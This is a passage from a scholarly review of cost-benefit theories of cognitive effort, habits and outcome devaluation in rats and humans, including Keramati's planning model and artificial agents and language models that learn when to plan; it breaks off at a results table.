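A later preregistered study, *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history* (Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues, 2026), raises a more serious doubt. The team, which included Otto and Daw, repeated the Simon task with 68 people. People again made more mistakes after rich periods, specifically on trials where the circle appeared on the wrong side, but they did not respond faster. An earlier follow-up, *The Average Reward Rate Modulates Behavioral and Neural Indices of Effortful Control* (Lin, Ristic and colleagues,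 2022), had also found an effect on accuracy but not on speed. If people were saving time because it had become more valuable, they should have responded faster.

Spronkers and colleagues then recalculated the average with every correct response counting as 1, however much it had earned. This accuracy rate predicted mistakes better than the reward rate, and adding the reward rate did not improve the prediction. The accuracy rate also predicted mistakes in 120 practice trials that earned no rewards. The researchers suggest that people ease off when they have been doing well and concentrate more when they have been making mistakes.

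Part of the accuracy effect could be a statistical artifact. If someone gets 90% of trials right overall and 95% right in the first half, they must have got 85% right in the second half, even if the good start was luck and their effort never changed. An analysis that estimates a separate baseline for each person, as this one did, can therefore make good performance seem to cause worse performance later. The distortion is larger in shorter sequences, which might be one reason the effect was so strong in the practice trials. Running the same analysis on simulated people whose accuracy never changes would test this.

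The replication weakens the evidence for the opportunity-cost view but isn't evidence against it. People didn't respond to the reward on offer or, apparently, to the size of the rewards they had received. They may have ignored the amounts, in which case the experiment didn't change what they thought their time was worth.

### How long the stakes stay high

Because the average updates slowly in Otto and Daw's model, experiments with blocks of high stakes would need long blocks, and the later trials would be the most informative. Suppose the person in the example moves from a block where they earn 3 points a second to one where they earn 15, and learns the average at the rate that Otto and Daw estimated. At first, half a second still seems to cost 1.5 points, so planning seems worthwhile. After about 4.7 minutes, the estimated cost passes 5 points, and the person should stop planning. A person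 with a fixed cost would plan throughout the block.

*The Cost of Regulating Effort* (Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues, 2025) used much shorter runs. In four experiments, people judged the direction of moving dots or did the Stroop task, and cues showed the reward and difficulty of either the next trial or the next six. People used the cues only when the cues applied to several trials. This suggests that changing the level of effort has its own cost, so a change is worthwhile only if the new level will be useful for a while.

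That might be why the reward on offer had no effect in Otto and Daw's experiments, where it changed on every trial. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the stakes effect, since players in the two-step task do respond to stakes cues that apply to a single trial. Six trials are also too few to test the effect of the opportunity cost of time. If they took 20 seconds in total, a person's estimate of the average reward would move only 6% of the way to the new average at Otto and Daw's learning rate.

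### Choosing between good options

People might also think less when all their options are good. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalyzed 40 datasets from experiments in which people chose between two options and could take as long as they liked. The choices involved snacks, numbers, the brightness of patches, and symbols that people had learned to associate with rewards. They controlled for the difference in value between the options, which determines how hard the choice is.

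People responded about 3.4% faster for each standard deviation increase in the combined value of the options. Their accuracy fell in judgments of brightness but showed no overall change in the other kinds of choice.

The value of computation doesn't predict this speed-up from the gain alone, because adding 20 points to both A and B leaves the gain from planning at 1 point. Choosing the wrong option loses no more points than before. A higher opportunity cost of time could explain faster responses, but if people were thinking less to save time, their choices should also have generally got worse. Pirrone and colleagues show in simulations that the speed-up could come from the way the brain accumulates evidence. In their model, the options compete, and the amount of evidence needed for a decision falls over time. Higher values make the model respond faster, and its accuracy can go up or down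 depending on the settings. Fast responses to valuable options are therefore poor evidence that people are taking the opportunity cost of time into account.

### Planning while doing something else

*The Curse of Planning* (Otto and colleagues, 2013) provides more direct evidence that planning takes up mental capacity. It reports that people relied more on cached values when they had to do a demanding second task at the same time. This reliance changed from trial to trial with the demands of that task, and people's response times reflected how much computation their strategy required.

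The result supports the opportunity-cost view's premise that planning competes with other tasks for a limited capacity, but it doesn't show that people chose to plan less because the second task was a better use of that capacity. They may have been unable to do both. An experimenter could test this by varying the payment for the second task while keeping its difficulty fixed. If people plan less when the second task pays more, the value of the alternative must affect how much they plan. If only the second task's difficulty matters, the result would reflect a limit on capacity rather than an opportunity cost.

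### Effort that attracts and fatigue that persists

Both views have to explain why people do crosswords and play chess for fun. Bolenz and colleagues cite evidence that people with a high need for cognition spend time on demanding tasks for no reward, and need less extra money to choose a hard task over an easy one. Effort can also become attractive because rewards have often followed it, an effect psychologists call learned industriousness.

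On the opportunity-cost view, someone who does a crossword on a train may have no better use for their mind, so the effort costs them little. To explain why they would pick a hard crossword over an easy one, both this view and the intrinsic-cost view have to add a reward from the effort itself, such as a sense of mastery. The extra payment people demand for a hard task is then the cost of the effort minus whatever they enjoy about it. Someone who demands nothing extra might find the effort costless, or might find it as interesting as it is tiring.

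Fatigue is a harder problem for the opportunity-cost view. In the study by Wiehler and colleagues, the two groups worked equally long and had the same things to do afterward, but only the group with the hard tasks shifted toward low-cost options. Wiehler and colleagues add that a person could switch to a better activity without feeling tired, and that people with burnout or depression are often too fatigued to enjoy the opportunities that fatigue is supposed to direct them to.

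Defenders of the opportunity-cost view point out that exhausted people often perform better when offered more money, so they can't have lost the ability to do the task. This is a good argument against theories in which effort uses up a supply, but a weaker one against Wiehler's theory, in which tired people can still exert control, but at a higher cost that a large enough reward can outweigh.

A stronger reply is that the alternatives weren't constant. The people with easy tasks had spare capacity all day to think about other things, while those with hard tasks had to put that thinking off. *The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs* (Agrawal, Daw and colleagues, 2022) treats fatigue and boredom as signs of opportunity costs that the brain tracks over time as it balances the demands of behavior and computation. If the brain uses idle moments to rehearse past experience, as in Dyna, rehearsal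 could become increasingly valuable over a day without them. This would explain the difference between the groups, but it's hard to test unless researchers can independently measure the value of the postponed thinking.

### Theories that combine the costs

Effort could have both kinds of cost. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* (2019) proposes a model that includes the energy a task uses, the pull of more pleasant activities and the limits on how much the brain can process at once. In the model, the brain's control processes also weaken gradually with time on a task.

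*Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* describes a more precise combination, in which people maximize their reward per unit of time after subtracting a separate cost of effort. In a self-paced cognitive control task, larger rewards for correct responses made people faster but no less accurate, while larger penalties for mistakes made them slower and more accurate. If people had responded to larger rewards only by deciding sooner, they should have made more mistakes. The model instead attributes the result to stronger attention, which takes effort. This is some evidence that effort has a cost beyond the value of the time it takes, although people could also have tried harder because the reward rose before they had adjusted their estimate of what their time was worth.

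In the example with A and B, a combined cost would be

cost of planning = fixed cost + seconds spent × average reward per second

Suppose planning has a fixed cost of 0.9 and takes a fifth of a second. At 3 points a second, the total cost is again 1.5, and the person doesn't plan. If all the rewards are five times larger, the total cost is 3.9, less than the gain of 5, so the person does plan. More planning in a long block of high-stakes trials would therefore show that part of the cost doesn't grow with the rewards, but it wouldn't show that time has no opportunity cost. To estimate both parts, an experimenter would have to separately vary the average reward and the planning time.

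## Whether cost-benefit theories explain insensitivity to outcome devaluation

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that long training makes rats less sensitive to outcome devaluation. According to Keramati and colleagues, moderately trained rats pressed a lever significantly less after experimenters paired the food with illness, while extensively trained rats pressed about as much as before. Many later experiments found the same, but Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) note in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* that researchers have had trouble replicating devaluation results in both rodents and people.

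According to Keramati, an animal that keeps working for food it no longer wants is still weighing the benefits of planning against the costs, even though it doesn't seem to be. It estimates the benefits from experience it had before the food lost its value.

### How practice ends planning

In Keramati's model, the agent works out an action's value by planning only if the value of perfect information about that action exceeds the reward it would forgo in the meantime. To calculate this value, the agent considers each amount *x* that the action might truly be worth. If the action is the one that looks best, and *v*₂ is the average cached value of the runner-up, then

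gain from learning *x* = *v*₂ − *x* if *x* is below *v*₂, and otherwise 0

For any other action, with *v*₁ as the average cached value of the action that looks best,

gain from learning *x* = *x* − *v*₁ if *x* is above *v*₁, and otherwise 0

The value of perfect information is the average of these gains, weighted by the probability the cached system assigns to each *x*. The agent estimates the cost from a running average of recent rewards, so it can calculate both without planning.

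The model was tested on a task like the one in Daw's simulations, in which a rat must press a lever before going to the food tray. Early in training, the cached values of pressing the lever and going straight to the tray were uncertain and close together, so planning seemed worthwhile. With practice the values moved apart until their distributions hardly overlapped, and after almost 100 trials the simulated rats had stopped planning.

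Some of the simulated rats had 40 training trials and others had 240. Devaluation then changed the food's reward from 1 to −1 in the model of the environment that the rats used for planning. It left the cached values unchanged, because a rat does not press the lever while it is learning to dislike the food. The rats with 40 trials were still planning, and their probability of pressing the lever fell immediately to 50%, the same as for going to the tray. The rats with 240 trials kept pressing the lever as before.

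The fall to 50% was small because the model's settings limited the probability of the better action to about 60%. The simulation explains why sensitivity declines with practice, but it doesn't predict how much practice a real rat needs, because the trial at which planning stops also depends on the settings.

Some independent evidence suggests that practiced rats stop planning. Rats often pause at a junction in a maze and turn their heads from one path to the other, which researchers interpret as a sign of deliberation. They do this less after long training. Keramati's model predicts this decline, but Daw's does not, because its planning system keeps running even when cached values control the choice.

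### Why two equally good levers stay sensitive

Long training does not always make rats insensitive to devaluation. In one experiment, rats practiced extensively with two levers available at the same time, one for food pellets and one for a sugar solution. When the experimenters devalued one reward, the rats immediately pressed its lever less than the other.

The example with A and B shows how the cost-benefit theory explains when agents become insensitive to outcome devaluation. Suppose that the agent loses only 0.3 points by planning, and that after practice A is equally likely to be worth 9 or 11. If B is worth 8, the agent will take A whatever it finds, so it gains nothing from planning. It therefore stops planning and won't notice if A's outcome loses its value. If B is worth 10, the agent gains 1 point by switching to B whenever A turns out to be worth 9. The expected gain from planning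 is then 0.5 points, so the agent keeps planning and will notice the devaluation.

This explanation requires the agent to stay uncertain about the values of the two levers. In Keramati's model it does, because the cached system discounts old evidence. An agent that weighted all its experience equally would become more and more certain of both values in a stable environment. The estimated gain from planning would eventually be too small to justify planning, even if the levers were equally good.

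The two-lever result also fits theories in which animals don't weigh the gain from planning. Daw and colleagues attribute the result to a shortage of data for learning cached values. On the repetition view, pressing each lever weakens the habit of pressing the other. Anthony Dickinson proposed that animals remain goal-directed only while they experience a connection between how much they respond and how much reward they get. Animals that switch between two levers keep experiencing this connection, because pressing one lever means missing the other's reward.

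Changing the rewards would separate some of these theories. The table gives the predictions that Keramati's group derived for behavior after long training.

| Levers available | Keramati's model | Daw's model | Dickinson's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, different rewards of equal value | Planning | Planning | Planning |
| Two levers, different rewards of clearly unequal value | Habit | Planning | Habit |
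| Two levers, same reward | Planning | Either | Habit |

In 2011, Keramati's group knew of no experiment that had offered two levers together, with either unequal rewards or the same reward. All three theories predict the results the group reports for one lever and for two equally good ones, so these results are not strong evidence for one theory over the others.

### When the estimate misses the change

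Suppose that B is worth 8 and planning costs 1.5, as in the original example, and that the agent has practiced until it is sure that A is worth 9 or 11. A's outcome then becomes worthless. The cached value of A stays the same, so the agent still calculates that planning would gain nothing. But planning would gain 8 points, or 6.5 after subtracting its cost, because the agent would discover that A is worth 0 and take B.

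Higher stakes make the mistake worse without making the agent more likely to plan. If all the rewards are five times larger, the agent still estimates the gain from planning at 0, although the real gain is now 40.

The estimate changes only if the agent can use news of the devaluation in making it. Suppose the agent hears that some outcome has become worthless and, before working out what A leads to, thinks there is a 10% chance that A leads to that outcome. The expected value of A falls from 10 to 9, so the agent would still choose A if it didn't plan. The estimated gain from planning is now 10% of 8, or 0.8 points, which is less than the cost of 1.5, so the agent doesn't plan. If all the rewards are five times larger and the cost stays the same, the estimated gain is 4, and the agent does plan. Larger rewards can therefore prompt an agent to check an old habit, but only if it has some reason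 to doubt the habit.

The estimate of exactly 0 comes from assuming that A has only two possible values. If the uncertainty about A instead follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, there is a 2% chance that A is worth less than 8, and the estimated gain from planning is about 0.0085 points. With a fixed cost of 1.5, the agent would plan only if the rewards were almost 180 times larger. In Keramati's model, where the cost rises in proportion to the rewards, even that increase would not be enough in the long run.

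Keramati's model cannot use news of a change, because it estimates the gain from planning entirely from cached values. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and note that people who hear about a change sometimes override a habit. They also propose an experiment to test whether an animal's knowledge of outcomes affects which system takes control.

Rats first get moderate training in finding food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. The experimenter then places them directly in that arm a few times, with food arriving at random or not at all. This makes the rats less sure what the arm contains but gives them no new experience at the junction. Finally, they enter the maze from the opposite end. A rat that plans will go to the same place, while a rat that repeats a stored response will make the same turn and end up in the other arm. Keramati's model predicts that the rats will go to the same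 place, because the cached values for the junction have not changed. Repeating the turn would instead support Daw's view that planning loses control when its predictions become less certain.

### Why planning should return during the test

The devaluation test delivers no food, so the cached value of pressing falls with each press. In the example, if A's outcome does not arrive and the learning rate is 0.1, the cached value of A falls from 10 to 9 and then to 8.1. If the standard deviation remains 1, the estimated gain from planning rises from 0.0085 to 0.08 and then to 0.35. The average reward also falls during the test, so the animal forgoes less reward by taking time to plan.

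In the simulations with 240 training trials, the gain eventually exceeded the cost, and the agents started planning again. The food's new value did not control their behavior until then. Keramati's model therefore predicts that overtrained rats will respond quickly at first and begin to hesitate later in the test. From that point, rats that still want the food should press more than rats that don't. Adding up the presses over the whole test could hide this difference.

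A late difference between the groups would be evidence against Zhang's model of habits and goals, in which pressing declined almost in parallel in the two groups after long training. It would not rule out reliability theories, because in Lee's version each missing pellet makes the cached values less reliable, which would also shift control back to planning.

People's response times show a similar pattern when they receive feedback. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned whether to respond to each of two stimuli. They took longer to start responding while learning the rule than once they knew it. When the researchers reversed the rule without warning, people slowed down again until they had learned the new one. Keramati's model reproduces this because unexpected results make the cached values less certain. However, the participants could see that the old rule had stopped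 working, so the experiment does not show what people do when an outcome's value changes and they receive no feedback.

### Overtraining people in the laboratory

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that, in their version of the experiment with snacks, people who had trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than people who had trained for one. But de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, failed to find an effect of longer training in five experiments, two of which repeated Tricomi's.

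In one experiment, 74 students pressed a left or right foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist on that side. Some practiced twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected one electrode and told the students that it could no longer shock them. Responses to the signal for that shock fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other shock. This sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, although the Bayes factor of 1.77 was only weak evidence of no difference.

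In a version with unpleasant noises and more training, 72 people practiced 4, 48 or 96 times with each warning signal before the researchers removed one earpiece. Responses to the signal for the devalued noise fell by an average of 79 points. The group with the most training was, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than the group with 48 repetitions. In another experiment, each person practiced some responses 32 times and others 160 times to earn coins, and the researchers again found no increase in habits with more practice.

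These results are hard to reconcile with Keramati's model in its original form, unless the training was too short to remove people's doubts. Under that model, people who were no longer planning should have ignored the news about the electrode. A cost-benefit theory can explain why they responded if it lets news change the estimated value of planning, but it must also explain why planning seemed worthwhile. An unnecessary press took only the effort of moving a foot, so people had almost nothing to gain by working out that they could stop. Perhaps the planning took hardly any effort, or people stopped because they thought the instructions required it.

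Later studies did not find an effect of longer training either. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that Pool's team, working in several laboratories, and Gera's team both found similar levels of apparently habitual responding after short and long training. Both teams suggested that most people already relied on habits as much as they could after the short training, so more practice made no difference. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues instead attribute these results to faulty devaluation. They also found no difference between short and long training in their own version of the experiment, which used money.

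In the experiments with shocks and noises, people mostly stopped making the devalued response, which doesn't fit the suggestion that people were already as habitual as they could be. Vázquez-Millán's explanation doesn't depend on habits. If people still had a reason to want the outcome, the experiment did not test whether they had stopped planning.

Researchers have also tested for habits with contingency degradation, in which the experimenter weakens the connection between an action and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that this test also did not detect habits after three days of training, although people's response rates had leveled off after only three blocks.

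Everyday habits may also depend on conditions missing from most laboratories. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that such habits form over weeks or months in a familiar setting, while laboratory training is usually short and concentrated. It reports that habits did form in people who could choose when to respond. If short training explains why other experiments failed to produce habits, those experiments are weak evidence against cost-benefit theories, because people may still have had enough doubt to make planning worthwhile. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure people's doubt separately instead of inferring it from whether they planned.

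### People who plan during training

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, looked at differences between people rather than in training. They gave 90 people a two-step task that alternated between a game for gold coins and a game for silver ones. Each choice cost 1 cent and each coin was worth 25 cents. After 200 trials, they told participants that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind would be worthless. They then counted how often participants chose to play each game when the results were hidden.

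People who had planned more during training were more sensitive to the devaluation. An increase of one standard deviation in planning predicted about 1.3 more plays of the still-valuable game relative to the worthless one, out of ten chances at each. Reliance on cached values during training did not predict sensitivity. In a second experiment, 95 people chose between two options that usually led to different kinds of coin, and again only planning predicted sensitivity.

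Many of the insensitive participants must have known that the coins had lost their value. In the first experiment, participants had four seconds to collect any coins they liked from a display, and they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. This preference did not predict how often a person later paid to play for worthless coins, so misunderstanding the coins' value probably doesn't explain most of the behavior.

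The value of computation can explain why someone would avoid a worthless coin on the screen but still pay to play for it. The coin's value is obvious when it is on the screen, but choosing whether to play requires thinking about what the game leads to. If past experience has made people confident that playing is worthwhile, they may not think that far ahead. They also had little to lose, since playing the worthless game in all ten test trials cost only 10 cents.

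But the experiment did not vary the length of training or the rewards at stake in the test, so it did not test whether people took either into account. Some people may simply find planning easier, both in training and in the test. Cached values predicted nothing, which is a problem for any theory in which stronger cached control produces stronger habits. This finding fits the view that insensitivity mainly reflects a lack of planning, whatever people do instead.

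### What reward size meant in the imaging study

*Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior* (Stein, Ruge and colleagues, 2025), a brain-imaging study, seems to bear more directly on the effect of stakes. People played eight virtual slot machines. On each machine, one of two keys produced a chip with a picture of a house or a face, which the casino exchanged for either 10 or 100 virtual dollars. Each play cost 5 dollars, which people got back if they pressed the wrong key.

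In some blocks, the casino refused to exchange one kind of chip, which made it worthless. People then did best to press the usual key on machines that gave the other kind, and the opposite key on machines that gave the worthless kind. The researchers hid the results during these blocks. The 57 people in this analysis made slips, pressing the usual key, in 10.2% of their responses on machines with worthless chips. They also pressed the wrong key 6.8% of the time when the chip was still valuable, so some of the slips were probably ordinary errors. The size of the reward had no detectable effect on either kind of mistake.

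This is not evidence against cost-benefit theories, because reward size did not change what people lost by slipping. A worthless chip earned nothing whether the machine used to pay 10 or 100 dollars. Pressing the old key lost the 5 dollars, and pressing the other key got them back. Half of the machines gave worthless chips in each block, so for someone who would otherwise press the old key, checking the chip was worth an average of 2.50 dollars on either kind of machine. If people estimated the value of computation from the current rules, reward size should therefore have no effect on slips.

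Cached control could predict an effect of reward size, because the old key has a higher stored value on a machine that used to pay 100 dollars. But each person had only eight trials with worthless chips for each reward size, so the experiment might have missed a modest difference. People had also practiced with each machine only a few dozen times.

An experimenter could test the effect of stakes by training all the responses equally and then varying the penalty for a slip. If people lost 5 dollars for responding for some worthless chips and 50 dollars for others, a cost-benefit theory that took new information into account would predict fewer slips with the larger penalty. Keramati's model would predict no difference, because it uses only cached values to estimate the gain from planning.

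### Habits under time pressure

Longer training does seem to affect people when they have little time to respond. Rafei's group describes a 2019 study in which Hardwick and colleagues taught people which response went with each stimulus and then changed some of the pairs, a procedure called remapping. People had to respond in time with the last of four tones, and the researchers varied how long the stimulus appeared before that tone. After 4 or 20 days of practice, people were more likely to make the old response, but only when they had little time to prepare.

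*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people switched between two sets of learned responses. When people responded after about half a second to one second, those with extra training were more biased toward the set they had practiced most. This effect had largely disappeared when they responded after 2.5 to 3 seconds.

Remapping changes which response is correct but leaves the value of the outcome unchanged. Rafei and colleagues therefore tested whether time pressure would also reveal habits after devaluation. Participants helped a character called Sam contact four organizations by choosing "phone" or "bike". Two organizations let Sam meet people, and the other two let Sam spend time in nature. Each participant completed 1,440 training trials over six days, or 360 for each organization.

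The researchers told one group that Sam had become bored with one of the outcomes, so participants should no longer respond to the organizations that led to it. This group had 29 people, after 12 of the original 42 missed training sessions and one did not meet the accuracy requirement. The other group learned that two organizations now required the opposite response. It had 28 people, after 6 of the original 34 dropped out or did not meet the accuracy requirement. In 360 test trials, both groups had to respond at a fixed tone, between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after they saw the organization.

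The researchers expected old responses to become less common in both groups as preparation time increased. The table shows the change in percentage points from the shortest preparation times (0.2 to 0.5 seconds).

| Preparation time | Devaluation, all 29 people | Devaluation, two people excluded | Remapping, 28 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | +3.8 | +0.7 | −19.4 |
| 0.8–1.1 seconds | +6.6 | +3.4 | −26.7 |
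| 1.1–1.4 seconds | +5.6 | +2.4 | −27.8 |

With all 29 people included, old responses after devaluation significantly increased at the two longest preparation times. Much of this increase came from two people who did the opposite of the instructions. When the researchers excluded them, only the increase at 0.8 to 1.1 seconds remained significant.

The increase is also misleading because people under time pressure often failed to respond at all. At the shortest preparation times, they withheld 21.5% of responses even when the outcome was still valuable. On trials with a devalued outcome, withholding was correct, so a person who was merely too slow seemed to have good control. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with a habit index:

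habit index = 1 − (share of responses when valued − share of responses when devalued)

The index is 0 for a person who always responds for the valued outcome and never for the devalued one, and 1 for a person who makes no distinction between them. The average index was 0.38 at the shortest preparation times and 0.32 at the longest, so by this measure habits declined slightly with more preparation time. In the remapping group, a similar index fell from 0.50 to 0.10.

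People in the test had to respond at the tone, however quickly they decided, so thinking for longer did not delay their response. The results therefore show whether people could work out the new response before the tone, but not whether they weighed the value of a better response against the time needed to find it.

The remapping result fits the value of computation if people took the new instructions into account and kept trying to find the new response, but sometimes ran out of time. It fits Zhang's model at least as well, because there the old response starts with an advantage that current goals can overcome. If practice had instead made people so confident that they saw no reason to plan, an extra half-second should have made little difference.

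Devaluation also requires people to withhold a response, while remapping requires them to replace it with another. Rafei's group describes an experiment by Du and Haith in which, after one day of training, people had more trouble replacing a practiced response than withholding it. More practice made withholding harder only when the researchers used associations people had learned long before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

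Rafei's experiment also had no group with minimal training, so it doesn't show that long practice caused the mistakes. Because there were only two possible responses, a random error could look like a habit. However, at the shortest preparation times people were correct on 89% of trials when the response had stayed the same and 64% when it had changed. Random errors alone would have affected both kinds of trial equally.

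### Where rival explanations fit better

Some of the mistakes after devaluation may have come from poor knowledge of what each action led to. Before the test, Rafei and colleagues asked people which outcome went with each organization. Average accuracy was 79%, down from 93% on the first day. The researchers corrected people's mistakes before continuing, but those who had known less still distinguished less between valued and devalued outcomes. This relation was significant only after the two people were excluded. It fits the goal-directed account of slips, in which people plan with wrong information. The researchers did not check whether participants had accepted that Sam was bored with the outcome.

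A cost-benefit theory could explain why people forget outcomes during training, since remembering what each organization offers has no benefit while the old responses keep working. But that would not explain how people decide whether to plan in the test. If they remember the wrong outcome, planning for longer would not necessarily correct the mistake.

Evidence that repetition itself strengthens habits is harder for cost-benefit theories to explain. Nebe and colleagues designed a task that varied how often people chose an option separately from how much reward it brought. In another task, people followed instructions about what to choose and received no reward. Options that people had chosen more often during training produced stronger habits in the test, as the repetition view predicts. In Keramati's model, repetition matters only because it makes the agent more certain about rewards, so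 the model doesn't explain why habits would form without reward.

This repetition effect had little relation to measures of habit that depend on value, and Nebe's team found no evidence that different laboratory tests of habit measured the same thing. A cost-benefit theory might therefore explain why rats with one lever stop planning while rats with two equally good levers continue, even if repetition explains why people make old responses when they have to act quickly. The human devaluation experiments don't show how much each process contributes, because few of them reliably produced habits and those described here did not vary how much people could lose by acting out of habit.

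A more direct test would give people enough practice to form a habit, tell them that its outcome had lost its value, and check that they remembered both the outcome and the news. It would then vary the penalty for the old response and give people unlimited time to respond. If they kept making the old response despite a large penalty, neither mistaken beliefs nor a lack of time could easily explain it. Keramati's model could, because its estimate of the gain from planning does not take the news into account. To distinguish this explanation from repetition, the experimenter could give another group the same amount of practice with two options of nearly equal value. Keramati's model predicts that this group would continue to plan and would respond to the news, while the repetition view predicts equally strong habits in both groups.

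## How artificial agents learn when to plan, and where the learning fails

Researchers have to infer how much people plan and how much effort it takes, but in artificial agents they can set a penalty for planning, record every plan, and run the same agent with and without planning to measure how much planning helps. Most of these agents learn from rewards when to plan, as people may, instead of calculating the value of computation before each decision. They can therefore keep following a learned rule in situations where it no longer works well.

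### A controller that chooses when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) built an agent with a fast policy, a planner, and a controller. The fast policy, a form of cached behavior, outputs an action immediately, while the planner searches ahead. The controller chooses between them repeatedly until the agent reaches its goal. Callaway and colleagues' method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, instead selects computations for one decision at a time.

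The fast policy consists of four neural networks that learned to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. It does well on those tasks and often badly on the others. The planner works well on all the tasks because the researchers gave it an accurate model. It can search to a depth of 15%, 30% or 50% of the task's maximum length.

All costs are in units of time. Each action takes 1 unit, and planning *k* steps ahead takes another *αk*, so

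time for a plan of *k* steps = *αk* + *k*

With the default *α* of 0.5, making and carrying out a ten-step plan takes 15 units. The fast policy spends no time on planning, so the ten-step plan is worthwhile if the fast policy would need more than 15 actions to get equally far. Once the agent has a plan, it carries out all of it before the controller chooses again.

The controller's inputs are the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a score for the fast policy's uncertainty. It receives these for the current decision and the three before it. When the possible moves are discrete, the researchers average the four networks' probabilities for each move and calculate

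uncertainty = −(sum over moves of *p* × ln *p*)

If all four networks assign a probability of 100% to left, the uncertainty is 0. If two assign 100% to left and the other two assign 100% to up, each move has an average probability of 50% and the uncertainty is 0.69. For continuous movements, the uncertainty is the variance of the networks' outputs.

The controller does not receive the raw state, such as a picture of the maze. Labiosa and Hanna reasoned that a controller trained on raw states would share the fast policy's weakness and could learn what to do in familiar mazes but fail in unfamiliar ones, whereas disagreement among the networks can be a useful sign in any maze. The score also falls as the fast policy improves, so the controller can stop planning where it is no longer needed. None of the inputs requires a search, so deciding whether to plan takes almost no time, which avoids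 the regress.

This protection depends on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong. If all four confidently choose the same bad move, the score is 0. The controller then has to rely on other signs of trouble, such as a distance to the goal that has stopped shrinking.

### When the controller planned

Labiosa and Hanna tested the agent in five environments. In Box Push, it moves three boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the task impossible. In DoorKey, it fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In Fetch, it steers a robot arm around obstacles. In Maze and Navigation, it finds its way to a goal, moving in separate steps on a grid in Maze and continuously in Navigation. The table compares the agent's average time per task with that of agents that always used the same option.

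| Environment | With controller | Fast policy only | Short plans only | Medium plans only | Long plans only | Controller's choices that were fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 24.3 | 133.0 | 306.1 | 44.7 | 59.8 | 44% |
| DoorKey | 25.1 | 135.2 | 126.7 | 27.2 | 32.0 | 24% |
| Fetch | 12.2 | 132.4 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 89.6 | 37.8 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 20% |

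The controller did best in every environment, though only by a small margin in DoorKey and Navigation. But these comparisons don't show that it needed to learn from rewards. A fixed rule, such as planning whenever the uncertainty score passes a threshold, might have done nearly as well.

Labiosa and Hanna trained controllers with one input removed at a time to find out which inputs mattered. The average time across the five environments was 24.1 with all the inputs, 43.5 without the history and 36.8 without the uncertainty score. Removing the distance or the previous choice made less difference. Most of the added time came from Box Push, where mistakes can be permanent. In the other four environments, the average rose only from 24.1 to 26.8 without the history and to 27.6 without the uncertainty score. They suggest that in some environments the controller can use the distance and the history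 to detect when the fast policy is performing poorly.

The researchers also trained the controller under different conditions. When they increased the penalty for planning, the controller planned less, even on some tasks where the fast policy acted poorly. This fits the value of computation, since a bad action can lose less reward than the penalty for a good plan. The controller used the fast policy more as that policy became competent on more tasks, and stopped planning when it was competent on all of them. Making the results of actions slightly random raised the share of fast choices from about 45% to 70%, mainly because the controller made fewer long plans. When actions sometimes fail, an agent that follows a long plan without checking it goes further off course.

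Raising the penalty for planning reduced the number of short, medium and long plans by about the same proportion. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that the controller learned when to plan but not how far. That seems a little too strong, because the controllers settled on only long plans in Box Push and only short ones in Navigation.

In a further experiment, the fast policy kept learning from the agent's plans. As it improved, its uncertainty fell and the controller planned less, until the agent acted entirely on the fast policy. Practice ends planning in a similar way in Keramati and colleagues' model of habits. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether their controller would resume planning if the fast policy got worse.

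### Language models that decide when to write a plan

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it acts as an agent in a game, it can write a plan before its next action or write only the action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to do both, so it serves as the fast policy, the planner and the controller. To plan, the model starts its output with a marker and then writes the plan, which stays in its input until it writes a new one.

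One account applies the value of computation to planning. An agent should plan when the expected improvement over keeping its old plan outweighs the tokens, delay and instability that planning adds. Instability means that an agent with imperfect plans may keep changing course and finish none of them. The agent doesn't calculate these quantities, but training is supposed to teach it to behave as though it had.

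Paglieri and colleagues first tested an untrained agent, a 70-billion-parameter model, in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather resources and make tools. The agent scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps, and 0.349 when it planned at every step. In a second game, where it had to find a path through a partly hidden network, the agent backtracked most often when it planned at every step.

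The games wait for the agent to move, so an agent that planned at every step lost no time. Extra information that takes no time to get can't hurt an ideal reasoner, so that agent's lower score must come from faults in its plans or in how it used them. Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because they tended to plan always or never.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by the larger model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then played the game itself and learned from rewards. A comparison model learned from the same games with the plans removed.

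| Training of the smaller model | Score without plans | Tokens | Score when free to plan | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 992 | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Rewards only | 0.274 | 505 | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Imitation, then rewards | 0.298 | 878 | 0.387 | 1,714 |

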